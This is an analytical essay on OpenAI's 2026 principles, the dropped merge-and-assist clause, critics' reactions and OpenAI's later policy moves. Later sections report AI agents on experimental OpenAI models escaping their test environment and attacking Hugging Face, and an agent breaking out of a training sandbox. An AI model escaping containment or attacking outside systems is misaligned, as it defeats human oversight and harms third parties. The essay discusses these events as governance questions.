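The best-known dispute about the clause took place inside OpenAI, seven years before Altman published the principles. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and its risks, discussed it in *OpenAI #16*, his commentary on the *New Yorker* investigation of Altman. According to the magazine, Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while the company was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. The top demand was to keep the "merge-and-assist" clause, and Altman agreed to it.

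In June (presumably of 2019, since OpenAI announced the investment that July), as the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now contained a provision allowing Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud, then got a colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei told the *New Yorker*. Altman says he does not remember this, and Mowshowitz corrected the magazine's "doesn't remember" to "claims he does not remember".

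The 80 per cent figure is rhetorical, since the clause is a small part of the Charter, but it shows how much of the Charter's value Amodei thought depended on that clause. He now runs the company that would have the best claim to OpenAI's help, so he has an interest in how people remember the episode. However, he made the demand before Anthropic existed, and either company could easily check the wording of the Microsoft contract.

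A veto over mergers would still have let OpenAI carry out the clause by lending researchers to another project or sharing safety work with it, since the word "merge" does not appear in the Charter. But a merger is the most complete form of help, and probably the one that would do most to end a race, because two companies that remain separate can start competing again. Giving that decision to an investor was a serious concession, especially since OpenAI had announced four months before the investment that its investors would put the Charter first.

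OpenAI kept citing the clause in public after this. If Amodei's account is right and Microsoft's veto was still in force, OpenAI was reassuring readers of its 2023 post with a promise that Microsoft could partly block. Some critics date the loss of the promise to April 2026, but his account would mean it was lost several years earlier.

In June 2025 Altman wrote on his personal blog that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. The *New Yorker* suggested that this was arguably the moment when, under the Charter, OpenAI might stop competing and start cooperating. The post meets only part of the clause's condition, because Altman described the whole field as close to superintelligence and didn't name a careful rival that was likely to get there before OpenAI. But it does show how easily the moment could pass without anyone at OpenAI having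 to announce a decision.

### From "we commit" to "we believe"

Some critics were more concerned with how Altman wrote than with the clause. In TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’*, Graham Barlow argued that principles should be "clear and emphatic", and that OpenAI's new ones were softer and gave the company more room for manoeuvre. The title quotes one of Altman's closing lines, which Barlow read as describing how technology companies ship a product, learn from it, improve it and ship again. Barlow also thought OpenAI would have to become more competitive to get AI to everyone, because in practice wide distribution means releasing products faster and in more places.

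A doctor committed to doing no harm can still change a treatment when the evidence changes, so flexibility isn't a fault in itself. Barlow's criticism is more persuasive when applied to Altman's method of correcting mistakes, which works only if the mistakes are small enough to correct. OpenAI can notice and fix bad tax advice from ChatGPT, but the Charter's clause was for a situation in which developers might have no second chance, where a promise to learn quickly would be of little use.

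Altman left the clause out, but the defence he could offer is a reason to rewrite it to cover several rivals instead. He could say that firm promises also go wrong when the people who make them misjudge the future. In 2018 OpenAI pictured one careful project pulling ahead. By 2026 several companies were close together, and standing aside for one would not stop the others. Keeping to the letter of an outdated promise might do more harm than reconsidering it.

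*Their principles*, the Substack essay that called AGI a footnote in the new document, is the sharpest of the articles about wording. It calls the dropped passage "the merge clause" and describes it as a promise "to lose on purpose if losing was the safer outcome". This sums up well why the clause was unusual, since companies that promise to be careful rarely promise to lose. The essay also describes the Charter's "we commit, we will, we expect" as "the verbs of a fiduciary", and the new document's "we envision, we believe, we acknowledge" as "the verbs of a press release".

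The texts support the contrast between committing and believing. Altman never writes "we commit", and he writes "we believe" five times, while the Charter uses it once. "We envision" is weaker evidence because it appears only once in his post. What Altman believes matters more than how often he says so. When he writes about spreading power widely, "We believe the latter is much better", he takes a clear position that readers can disagree with, but he does not commit OpenAI to anything.

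The essay treats Altman's promise to be transparent about changes as the replacement for the merge clause, and compares its tone to the Politburo's. It leaves out a closer replacement, his sentence about working with "other AGI efforts" before going further. It also describes the line about trading "some empowerment for more resilience" as a company announcing in advance which principle it will abandon next. This criticism seems inconsistent with the first, since someone who regrets the loss of a safety promise should probably welcome a willingness to restrict users for safety's sake.

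Unlike most critics, the author concedes that "none of this is scandalous", because companies grow up and the promises they made when small later look embarrassing. The author says it would be scandalous to pretend that nothing had changed, and credits OpenAI because the new document "does not pretend". This is half right. Altman warns readers that OpenAI's principles can change, but he does not say that any particular promise has changed. A reader who knew only his post would not learn that OpenAI had ever offered to stop competing.

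Kashmir Reader's *Sam Altman has five new principles for OpenAI* (2026), an agency report, sums up the general worry well: "A principle that can bend with evidence can also bend with market pressure." Its sentence about the document feeling "softer and more flexible" is almost word for word Barlow's, but doesn't credit him. The report also describes OpenAI as competing against rivals "it once promised to help", though OpenAI only promised to help a careful project that was close to AGI, not its competitors in general.

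If OpenAI published its reasons each time it changed a rule, outsiders could tell whether it was responding to evidence or to market pressure. For example, a report showing that a limit on biology questions had blocked thousands of students and stopped nobody dangerous would be a good reason to relax the limit, but a rival's more permissive chatbot would not. Altman's promise to explain "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change could lead to reports like this, but it may not extend to the everyday rules for its products.

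### Former employees and safety commentators

No well-known safety researcher or former OpenAI employee seems to have published a detailed reply to Altman's post, and most of those who criticised its wording were journalists and bloggers. Mowshowitz discussed the merge-and-assist clause about three weeks before the post, so he was not responding to it. The closest a watchdog came to a response was in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the clause, but that request was part of a review of the restructuring agreements.

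Former employees had said a lot about the Charter before April 2026, and their remarks fit the later argument so well that a reader could mistake them for part of it.

On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit for permission to file a brief. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that most of them had worked on AI safety and policy. The group, which included Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler and Jacob Hilton, accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it. In a separate declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote that the Charter "had been used as a smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff while providing "no real check" on the company's growth.

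Markov's reasoning was partly indirect. He said Altman had lied to employees about his part in making people who left sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and concluded that Altman was probably also lying about other things, including the Charter. That is a reason to distrust Altman, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had broken any particular promise in the Charter. Markov had moved to Anthropic, which gave him a reason to think badly of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI replied that its mission would stay the same and that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic, but it did not address what Markov said about Altman.

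Five of the twelve also signed the Not For Private Gain letter later that month, so the two documents together represent 17 former employees, not 22. Both opposed OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI then dropped that plan. Signatures from a year earlier can't show what these former employees think of the April 2026 principles, though they may well object to those too.

Rosie Campbell testified for Musk's side on 7 May 2026, after Altman had published the post, but The Mendocino Voice reports that she described events from 2023 and 2024. She had worked on a team that prepared for the risks of AGI and was especially worried about a few companies controlling too much of the technology. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work.

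Campbell's testimony is relevant to the principles, though she did not comment on them. Altman's first principle is to resist the concentration of power, and less than two years earlier OpenAI had closed a team that studied that danger. OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, so some of the work may have continued elsewhere, but Campbell didn't see an opening for the work she wanted to do.

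The jury also watched a recorded deposition by a former board member, whom The Mendocino Voice names as Natasha McCauley. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Her testimony also concerned 2023. It matters to the stop-and-assist clause because the directors would have to decide whether a rival was close to AGI and whether OpenAI was behind, and they would rely heavily on the chief executive for the facts.

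These people probably stayed silent about the post itself because many of them had already made their case in court papers and open letters, the trial began the next day, and a list of general aims gave them little to dispute. Their silence doesn't show that they approved of the post, or that they were all outraged by it.

### Whether OpenAI gave anything up

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the clause is formally still in force. In June 2026, after weeks of articles saying that OpenAI had dropped it, users noticed that it was still on the company's website. Willison had already written on 27 April, the day after Altman's post, that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. The statement in *Their principles* that "It is gone" is therefore true only of the new post, not of the Charter. The clause's presence on the website is weaker evidence of OpenAI's intentions,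 because companies leave old pages online for many reasons and OpenAI had agreed with California to keep this one up.

Another reply is that the clause was too vague to bind anyone, so OpenAI lost nothing by leaving it out. This is quite persuasive as a legal matter, because the trigger had weaknesses and no one had the power to enforce the clause. But a promise can affect a company even if no court enforces it. The *New Yorker* reported that OpenAI once dropped a plan to play governments off against each other for funding after several employees talked about quitting. Staff who had joined because of the Charter could have used the clause to apply similar pressure, which would be harder with a sentence that begins "we expect there will be periods".

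Precise promises don't always hold either. Four people who worked on or closely with OpenAI's superalignment team told the *New Yorker* that it got between one and two per cent of the company's computing power, not the promised 20. Mowshowitz was angriest that the team's leader was told the commitment had never been realistic. Someone could say the same of the stop-and-assist clause, and if OpenAI thinks so, it would be better for the company to say it before a rival gets close to AGI.

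A better argument for leaving the clause out, which Altman does not make, is that if OpenAI stopped competing and joined the leading project, the world's two strongest laboratories might become one. That would ease the race but put more power in fewer hands, which OpenAI is meant to resist under Altman's first principle. OpenAI made both promises in the Charter without discussing the conflict between them. Altman's sentence about collaborating with governments and other AGI efforts avoids this conflict, because several companies could agree to wait without any taking over the others.

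The restructuring may also have given OpenAI's directors a stronger duty than the clause did. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained, and says the most important is the rule that directors must consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions. Directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders if they treated standing aside for a careful rival as a safety decision, but could consider it if they treated the choice as business strategy. OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety", which would be good evidence that standing aside is a safety decision.

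By September, people inside OpenAI were discussing the danger behind the clause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, OpenAI helping a careful rival finish sooner would not be enough, because the rival would not be ready either. Altman's idea of waiting until the problems are solved fits this situation better than the Charter's clause. But it depends on other companies agreeing to wait, and OpenAI has not promised in either text to slow down if they refuse.

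## How OpenAI defended and used the principles from June to November 2026

OpenAI does not seem to have answered the April criticism point by point, but it kept using the principles. From June to November it had to apply them to some hard cases, including a cyberattack by its own AI systems. What the company said and did in those months is a better test of the critics' charges than the wording of Altman's post, because in April critics could mostly only guess how it would behave.

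### The policy agenda of 3 June

The agenda lists the laws and public programmes that OpenAI supports. It opens with the five principles. The rest covers subjects from child safety to data centres, and OpenAI presents it as a translation of those principles into policy.

The agenda's passages on regulation give some content to the democratization principle, which in April did not specify any decision that OpenAI would share with anyone. OpenAI backs three state measures on advanced AI (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) and praises their "enforceable accountability" for developers. It also wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models, but it does not ask for the Center to have the power to block a release.

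OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. One national rule would be easier to follow than fifty, and it might be stricter. But California's law was already in force, while Congress had not yet passed a federal one. A weak federal law could leave the public with less protection.

Tech Policy Press had criticised OpenAI's earlier "industrial policy" proposals along similar lines. The proposals included audits, incident reporting and wider access to AI, much like SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI had lobbied the governor to veto. The article allows that OpenAI may have thought a state was the wrong place for such rules. That explanation is less plausible after June, because OpenAI now supports state laws as a first step, though the company may have changed its mind.

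OpenAI also says that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over, which bears on universal prosperity. Very few of the world's workers earn more than that, so the same could be true of a product used mainly by well-off people. A breakdown by country would be more useful.

### The case for wide access

Five days later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's fullest argument that wide access is safer than concentrated control. It does not list the five principles, but it mostly defends democratization and universal prosperity.

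Altman and Pachocki begin with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, and say its spread contributed to longer lives and higher incomes. The comparison illustrates the benefits of access well, but they leave out that many American farms got power only after the federal government began lending money for rural lines in the 1930s, often to cooperatives that the farmers owned. Those farmers had some control over their supplier as well as access to electricity, and Altman and Pachocki propose nothing similar for AI.

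On safety, they first argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, presumably because everyone suffers when the few people in charge make a mistake or behave badly. If many people have AI, more of them can help build a "resilience ecosystem", the post's term for the institutions and systems that let society withstand disruption and recover from it. Their example is cars, which societies made broadly beneficial by adding seat belts, licences, crash tests and traffic laws. If safety develops this way, keeping AI in a few hands would delay it.

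The main question is whether defenders gain as much from access as attackers do. In software they might, since thousands of people looking for flaws to repair could outweigh a few criminals looking for flaws to exploit. With a new pathogen, one malicious person could do more damage than millions of well-meaning users could undo. OpenAI accepted this in a later post introducing its AI Futures work, which said that a world where any individual can "trivially cause great harm" to thousands or millions does not have the right balance of power. OpenAI's own view therefore implies a limit on access, but the company has not said where that limit is.

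In the June post, Altman and Pachocki partly answer The Decoder's charge that Altman treats access to AI as decentralisation. They reject a future in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability", which concerns who supplies AI as well as who uses it. They want companies, communities and countries to be able to build AI and hold power.

But the first of the three goals they set for OpenAI, building an automated AI researcher, works against this. The company expects that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff. They say alignment research needs this help, which is a serious reason. Still, a company with such a system could improve its models much faster than anyone without one, and they do not promise to share it. The third goal, a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, would spread a great deal of capability,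 but OpenAI would keep the automated researcher that develops the next version.

That third goal is also evidence against the early reports that OpenAI was losing interest in AGI. The term "AGI" appears six times in the June post, compared with twice in April.

The June post is firmer on resilience than the April one. In April, Altman had written only that he expected periods of collaboration. In June, he and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that could make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". OpenAI had already called for strong public oversight in its 2023 post on governing superintelligence, and for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits of AI systems. It admitted then that it did not know how to design such a mechanism, and neither June document describes one.

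As in April, critics could point to the timing. On 13 June, Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public and that 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection. A post about broad benefit is obviously useful to a company in that position, but this doesn't make the argument about fragile societies any better or worse.

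### Hugging Face and the September pause

In April, Altman promised to help secure open-source software. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack of about two and a half days by hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

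The attack exposed a gap in the resilience principle. Altman had centred the principle on iterative deployment, which relies on learning from each release. The models involved were experimental and still in testing, so the harm occurred before any release.

By September, OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the pace of development. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Outlook Business reported that Pachocki wanted governments and AI companies to cooperate on common safety standards because laboratories could not manage the risks alone.

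A company risks little by offering to slow down if its rivals do, because it keeps its position relative to them if they agree and doesn't have to slow down if one refuses. Altman went further on 23 September, when he addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he said OpenAI had slowed down "unilaterally" before and would do so again.

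The two main dangers he named were that people could lose control to AI systems and that a few people could use AI to gain too much power. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. No developer could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because none can show that a risk is zero. More practically, he demanded that companies not train models at all without a strong case that the models will stay under human control. This demand is stricter than anything in the April post, and it covers the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began.

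In the speech, Altman also repeated the democratization principle almost exactly, saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, but this time he added proposals. He wanted common standards for testing models and assessing risks, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, and a system for reporting incidents quickly. He also said the standards should not lock in the companies that already lead, which addresses the obvious suspicion that a leading company wants rules that protect its position.

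OpenAI did slow down that month. According to the company's account, reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent got out of a training sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

The pause is the best evidence against Business Insider's claim that the principles implicitly put competition first. OpenAI stopped its most important work without waiting for a rival to do the same, and later said that this came "at a real competitive cost". In doing so, it acted at least partly on the April sentence about solving serious problems before "proceeding further".

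It was a limited test, though, because OpenAI stopped only after an agent had escaped, and about two months after the Hugging Face attack. By then, stopping was close to the least the company could do. A better test would be a long pause over a danger that had not yet caused an incident, while a competitor was catching up.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not think the company's response was enough, and in November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations. A year earlier, his office's *Attorney General Bonta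 Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) had announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

The suit also suggests a reason why companies write vague principles. A state can sue much more easily over a definite assurance about how a company runs its tests than over a promise to "resist" the consolidation of power.

### The October interview

On 4 October *Politico* published an interview with Altman. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him as saying in it that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him in slightly different words.

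Altman said this 11 days after telling the Security Council that no catastrophic risk was acceptable. The two statements seem contradictory unless he was talking about different kinds of harm. Kanchwala notes in *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits* that Altman still rejected extreme risks, including a serious loss of control over AI. The empowerment principle had made the same distinction between catastrophic harm and "local harms" in April.

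Even so, OpenAI's emphasis had changed. In April it said it had a responsibility to minimise local harms and to err on the side of caution, but in October Altman was asking the world to accept some of those harms. A company can reduce harms and ask people to accept the rest, as carmakers do when they improve brakes and still sell cars that will kill people. But the people who are harmed are often not the ones who benefit, and it would be little comfort to the families in Tumbler Ridge that many other people found ChatGPT useful. The world also had no way to accept or refuse Altman's terms, which is awkward given his first principle.

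Altman defended wide access on the grounds that people will do far more good than bad with AI. According to *Altman*, a Swedish account by Malmén (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory in San Francisco should keep it, prevent anything bad and hand out the benefits. This is a fair argument against a single guardian, but, as in April, he compared wide access with the worst alternative. There are options in between, such as wide access to most AI systems and strict public control of a few. Altman presumably wants something like this himself, since he had just asked for international standards.

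The interview weakens the complaint that OpenAI hides behind pleasant generalities, because Altman acknowledged a downside that most chief executives would avoid mentioning. But it also strengthens the worry that the company will be quicker to relax limits on users than to tighten them.

Malmén's article also links to a *Financial Times* report in which an anonymous source sees no chance that Altman means to slow down, and to an *Atlantic* report about an OpenAI safety official who resigned over the company's direction. The source's view of Altman's intentions is weak evidence, especially so soon after the September pause. The resignation is stronger evidence because the official gave up a job.

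That month Altman told his staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. That would be an extreme concentration of power, nearly the opposite of the democratization principle, but Altman's describing the proposal does not mean he favoured it.

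### Limits on superintelligence

Altman was already arguing in early November that people must keep control of superintelligence, as the Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* reported. On 30 November, he and Brockman turned this argument into a proposal. OpenAI now called it a "core belief" that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future. It gave this belief as a reason both to keep building AI and "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

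Under the proposal, AI laboratories would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and could loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each new capability threshold, a laboratory would also have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

Safety researchers usually worry that an AI system might have the wrong goals, but Altman and Brockman are also concerned about systems with the right ones. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". For example, a government might always follow the advice of a well-meaning system because it is always right. If nobody could follow the reasoning any longer, the system would in effect be making the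 decisions that officials sign. A limit on the gap between AI and people might solve this problem, but better alignment would not.

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). If the words that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

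exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in 20 would score 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, while a better model that gave each a probability of one in ten would score ten. According to Constantin, OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ", and Pachocki had published the company's own scores the week before.

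Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate, and any laboratory could measure it on an agreed text before releasing a model. It is less suited to a limit "relative to people". Language models overtook people at guessing the next word years ago, when they were still much worse at most jobs, so a score does not easily show how far a model is from human ability. A company can also make a model more capable by giving it tools or training it on particular tasks, without improving its text prediction. Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI would instead tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what the models do.

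| Question | The principles, April 2026 | The proposal, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How capable should AI become? | No limit; OpenAI wants "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible | Limits relative to people, which can loosen over time |
| What must happen before going further? | OpenAI expects some periods of collaboration to solve serious problems | Each laboratory shows that its safeguards are sufficient at each threshold |
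| Who might have too much control? | A few companies that control superintelligence | AI itself, if people can no longer understand it |
| Who decides? | Democratic processes, "not just" AI laboratories | Society decides how far AI should exceed people; laboratories agree on shared limits |
| What would OpenAI give up? | Possibly "some empowerment", in some future period | Superintelligence itself, if building it meant losing human control |

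The last row shows the biggest change. OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and Altman and Brockman call this a commitment that every leading laboratory should make. This is closer in spirit to the Charter's stop-and-assist clause than anything in the April post, because the company again says it would give up its goal in some circumstances.

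Constantin criticized the post for leaving out where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, and what would happen to one that did not. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian specialist in online learning, called the post a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". He is right about the effect for now, because a limit without a number restricts nobody. But he is too harsh on the idea of a limit that moves, since a speed limit that rises when brakes improve still restricts drivers today.

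Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the announcement to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, because Altman is better placed than almost anyone to slow AI progress. OpenAI answers that shared rules are necessary so that careful laboratories do not fall behind. That is reasonable for a long slowdown, but a few hours before the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a delay without waiting for shared rules. Anthropic was postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are short, but outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps to them.

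### Whether OpenAI explained its changes

Altman had promised to explain when, how and why OpenAI's principles changed. By June their wording had barely changed. OpenAI's policy agenda repeats the first sentence of each principle almost word for word and links to the full post, but leaves out the rest, including the call for democratic decisions. Under adaptability, it keeps OpenAI's freedom to update its positions but omits the promise to be transparent about the updates. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* shortens the list again and changes "universal prosperity" to "prosperity", though the description underneath still refers to everyone.

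OpenAI did better on changes of substance, which matter more. By November, its main strategy had shifted from staged release to limits on capability and proof of safeguards. It announced this publicly and gave a reason that people can dispute, so it mostly kept its promise to say when and why it made changes.

OpenAI does not appear to have explained which of the five principles the November limits alter, or whether those limits now outrank the goal of making general AI available to as many people as possible. A cap on capability is very close to the trade Altman had imagined in April, in which users give up some empowerment for more resilience. OpenAI could have explained the change in one sentence by identifying the cap as that trade. A reader who wants to know OpenAI's current principles has to compare the Charter, the April post, the two June documents and the November proposal, and then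 guess which one takes precedence.

OpenAI's record on more routine disclosure is mixed. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog, the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its newest models. The law was SB 53, which OpenAI had praised in June for requiring this kind of public reporting. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents and set up a process for reporting them.

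### The OpenAI Report Card

In October, a year after the restructuring, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded OpenAI on its duties under the law and under its agreement with California. On nonprofit control, it concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". The same group had written to Bonta in May that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". On safety, the report card concluded that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission and had since dismantled safety teams. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly.

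The main claim about the boards is correct, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on the corporation's board as well. The agreement allows this because it required only one more Foundation director without a seat on the corporation's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September met that requirement.

Two of the Report Card's details are less fair. It calls the appointment "last minute", but it came almost seven weeks before the deadline. The Report Card also says that two finance executives who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, further entrenched the overlap. If no other directors joined or left that summer, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards before July. The proportion rose to nine of ten with the July appointments, then fell to nine of eleven with Christiano's, slightly lower than at the start.

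The overlap still matters because two directors cannot outvote nine. If four of the nine gave up their seats on the corporation's board, six of the Foundation's 11 directors would be free of that conflict. This would require no new appointments to the Foundation's board and would do more for its independence than any single safety specialist could.

The paper also lists business ties that came out in the Musk litigation. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Altman has about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which was in talks to sell OpenAI power. In all, he holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He has no direct equity in OpenAI, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because he can profit from what the company buys.

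The Report Card calls this a pattern of self-dealing, but the figures alone do not establish this, because whether the deals were improper depends on their terms and on whether the directors concerned took part in the decisions. But the April principles have no equivalent of OpenAI's promise in the Charter to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. A House of Representatives committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look at Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

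The section on safety is the least careful. It says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since dropping safety from its mission during the restructuring, then describes the closures as happening over about two years. Two of the four, the superalignment and AGI readiness teams, were closed in 2024, before the restructuring. The most damaging point is that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. In April, Harvey had given OpenAI its best marks for the Preparedness Framework, but a written procedure is worth much less if the company has broken up the team responsible for it.
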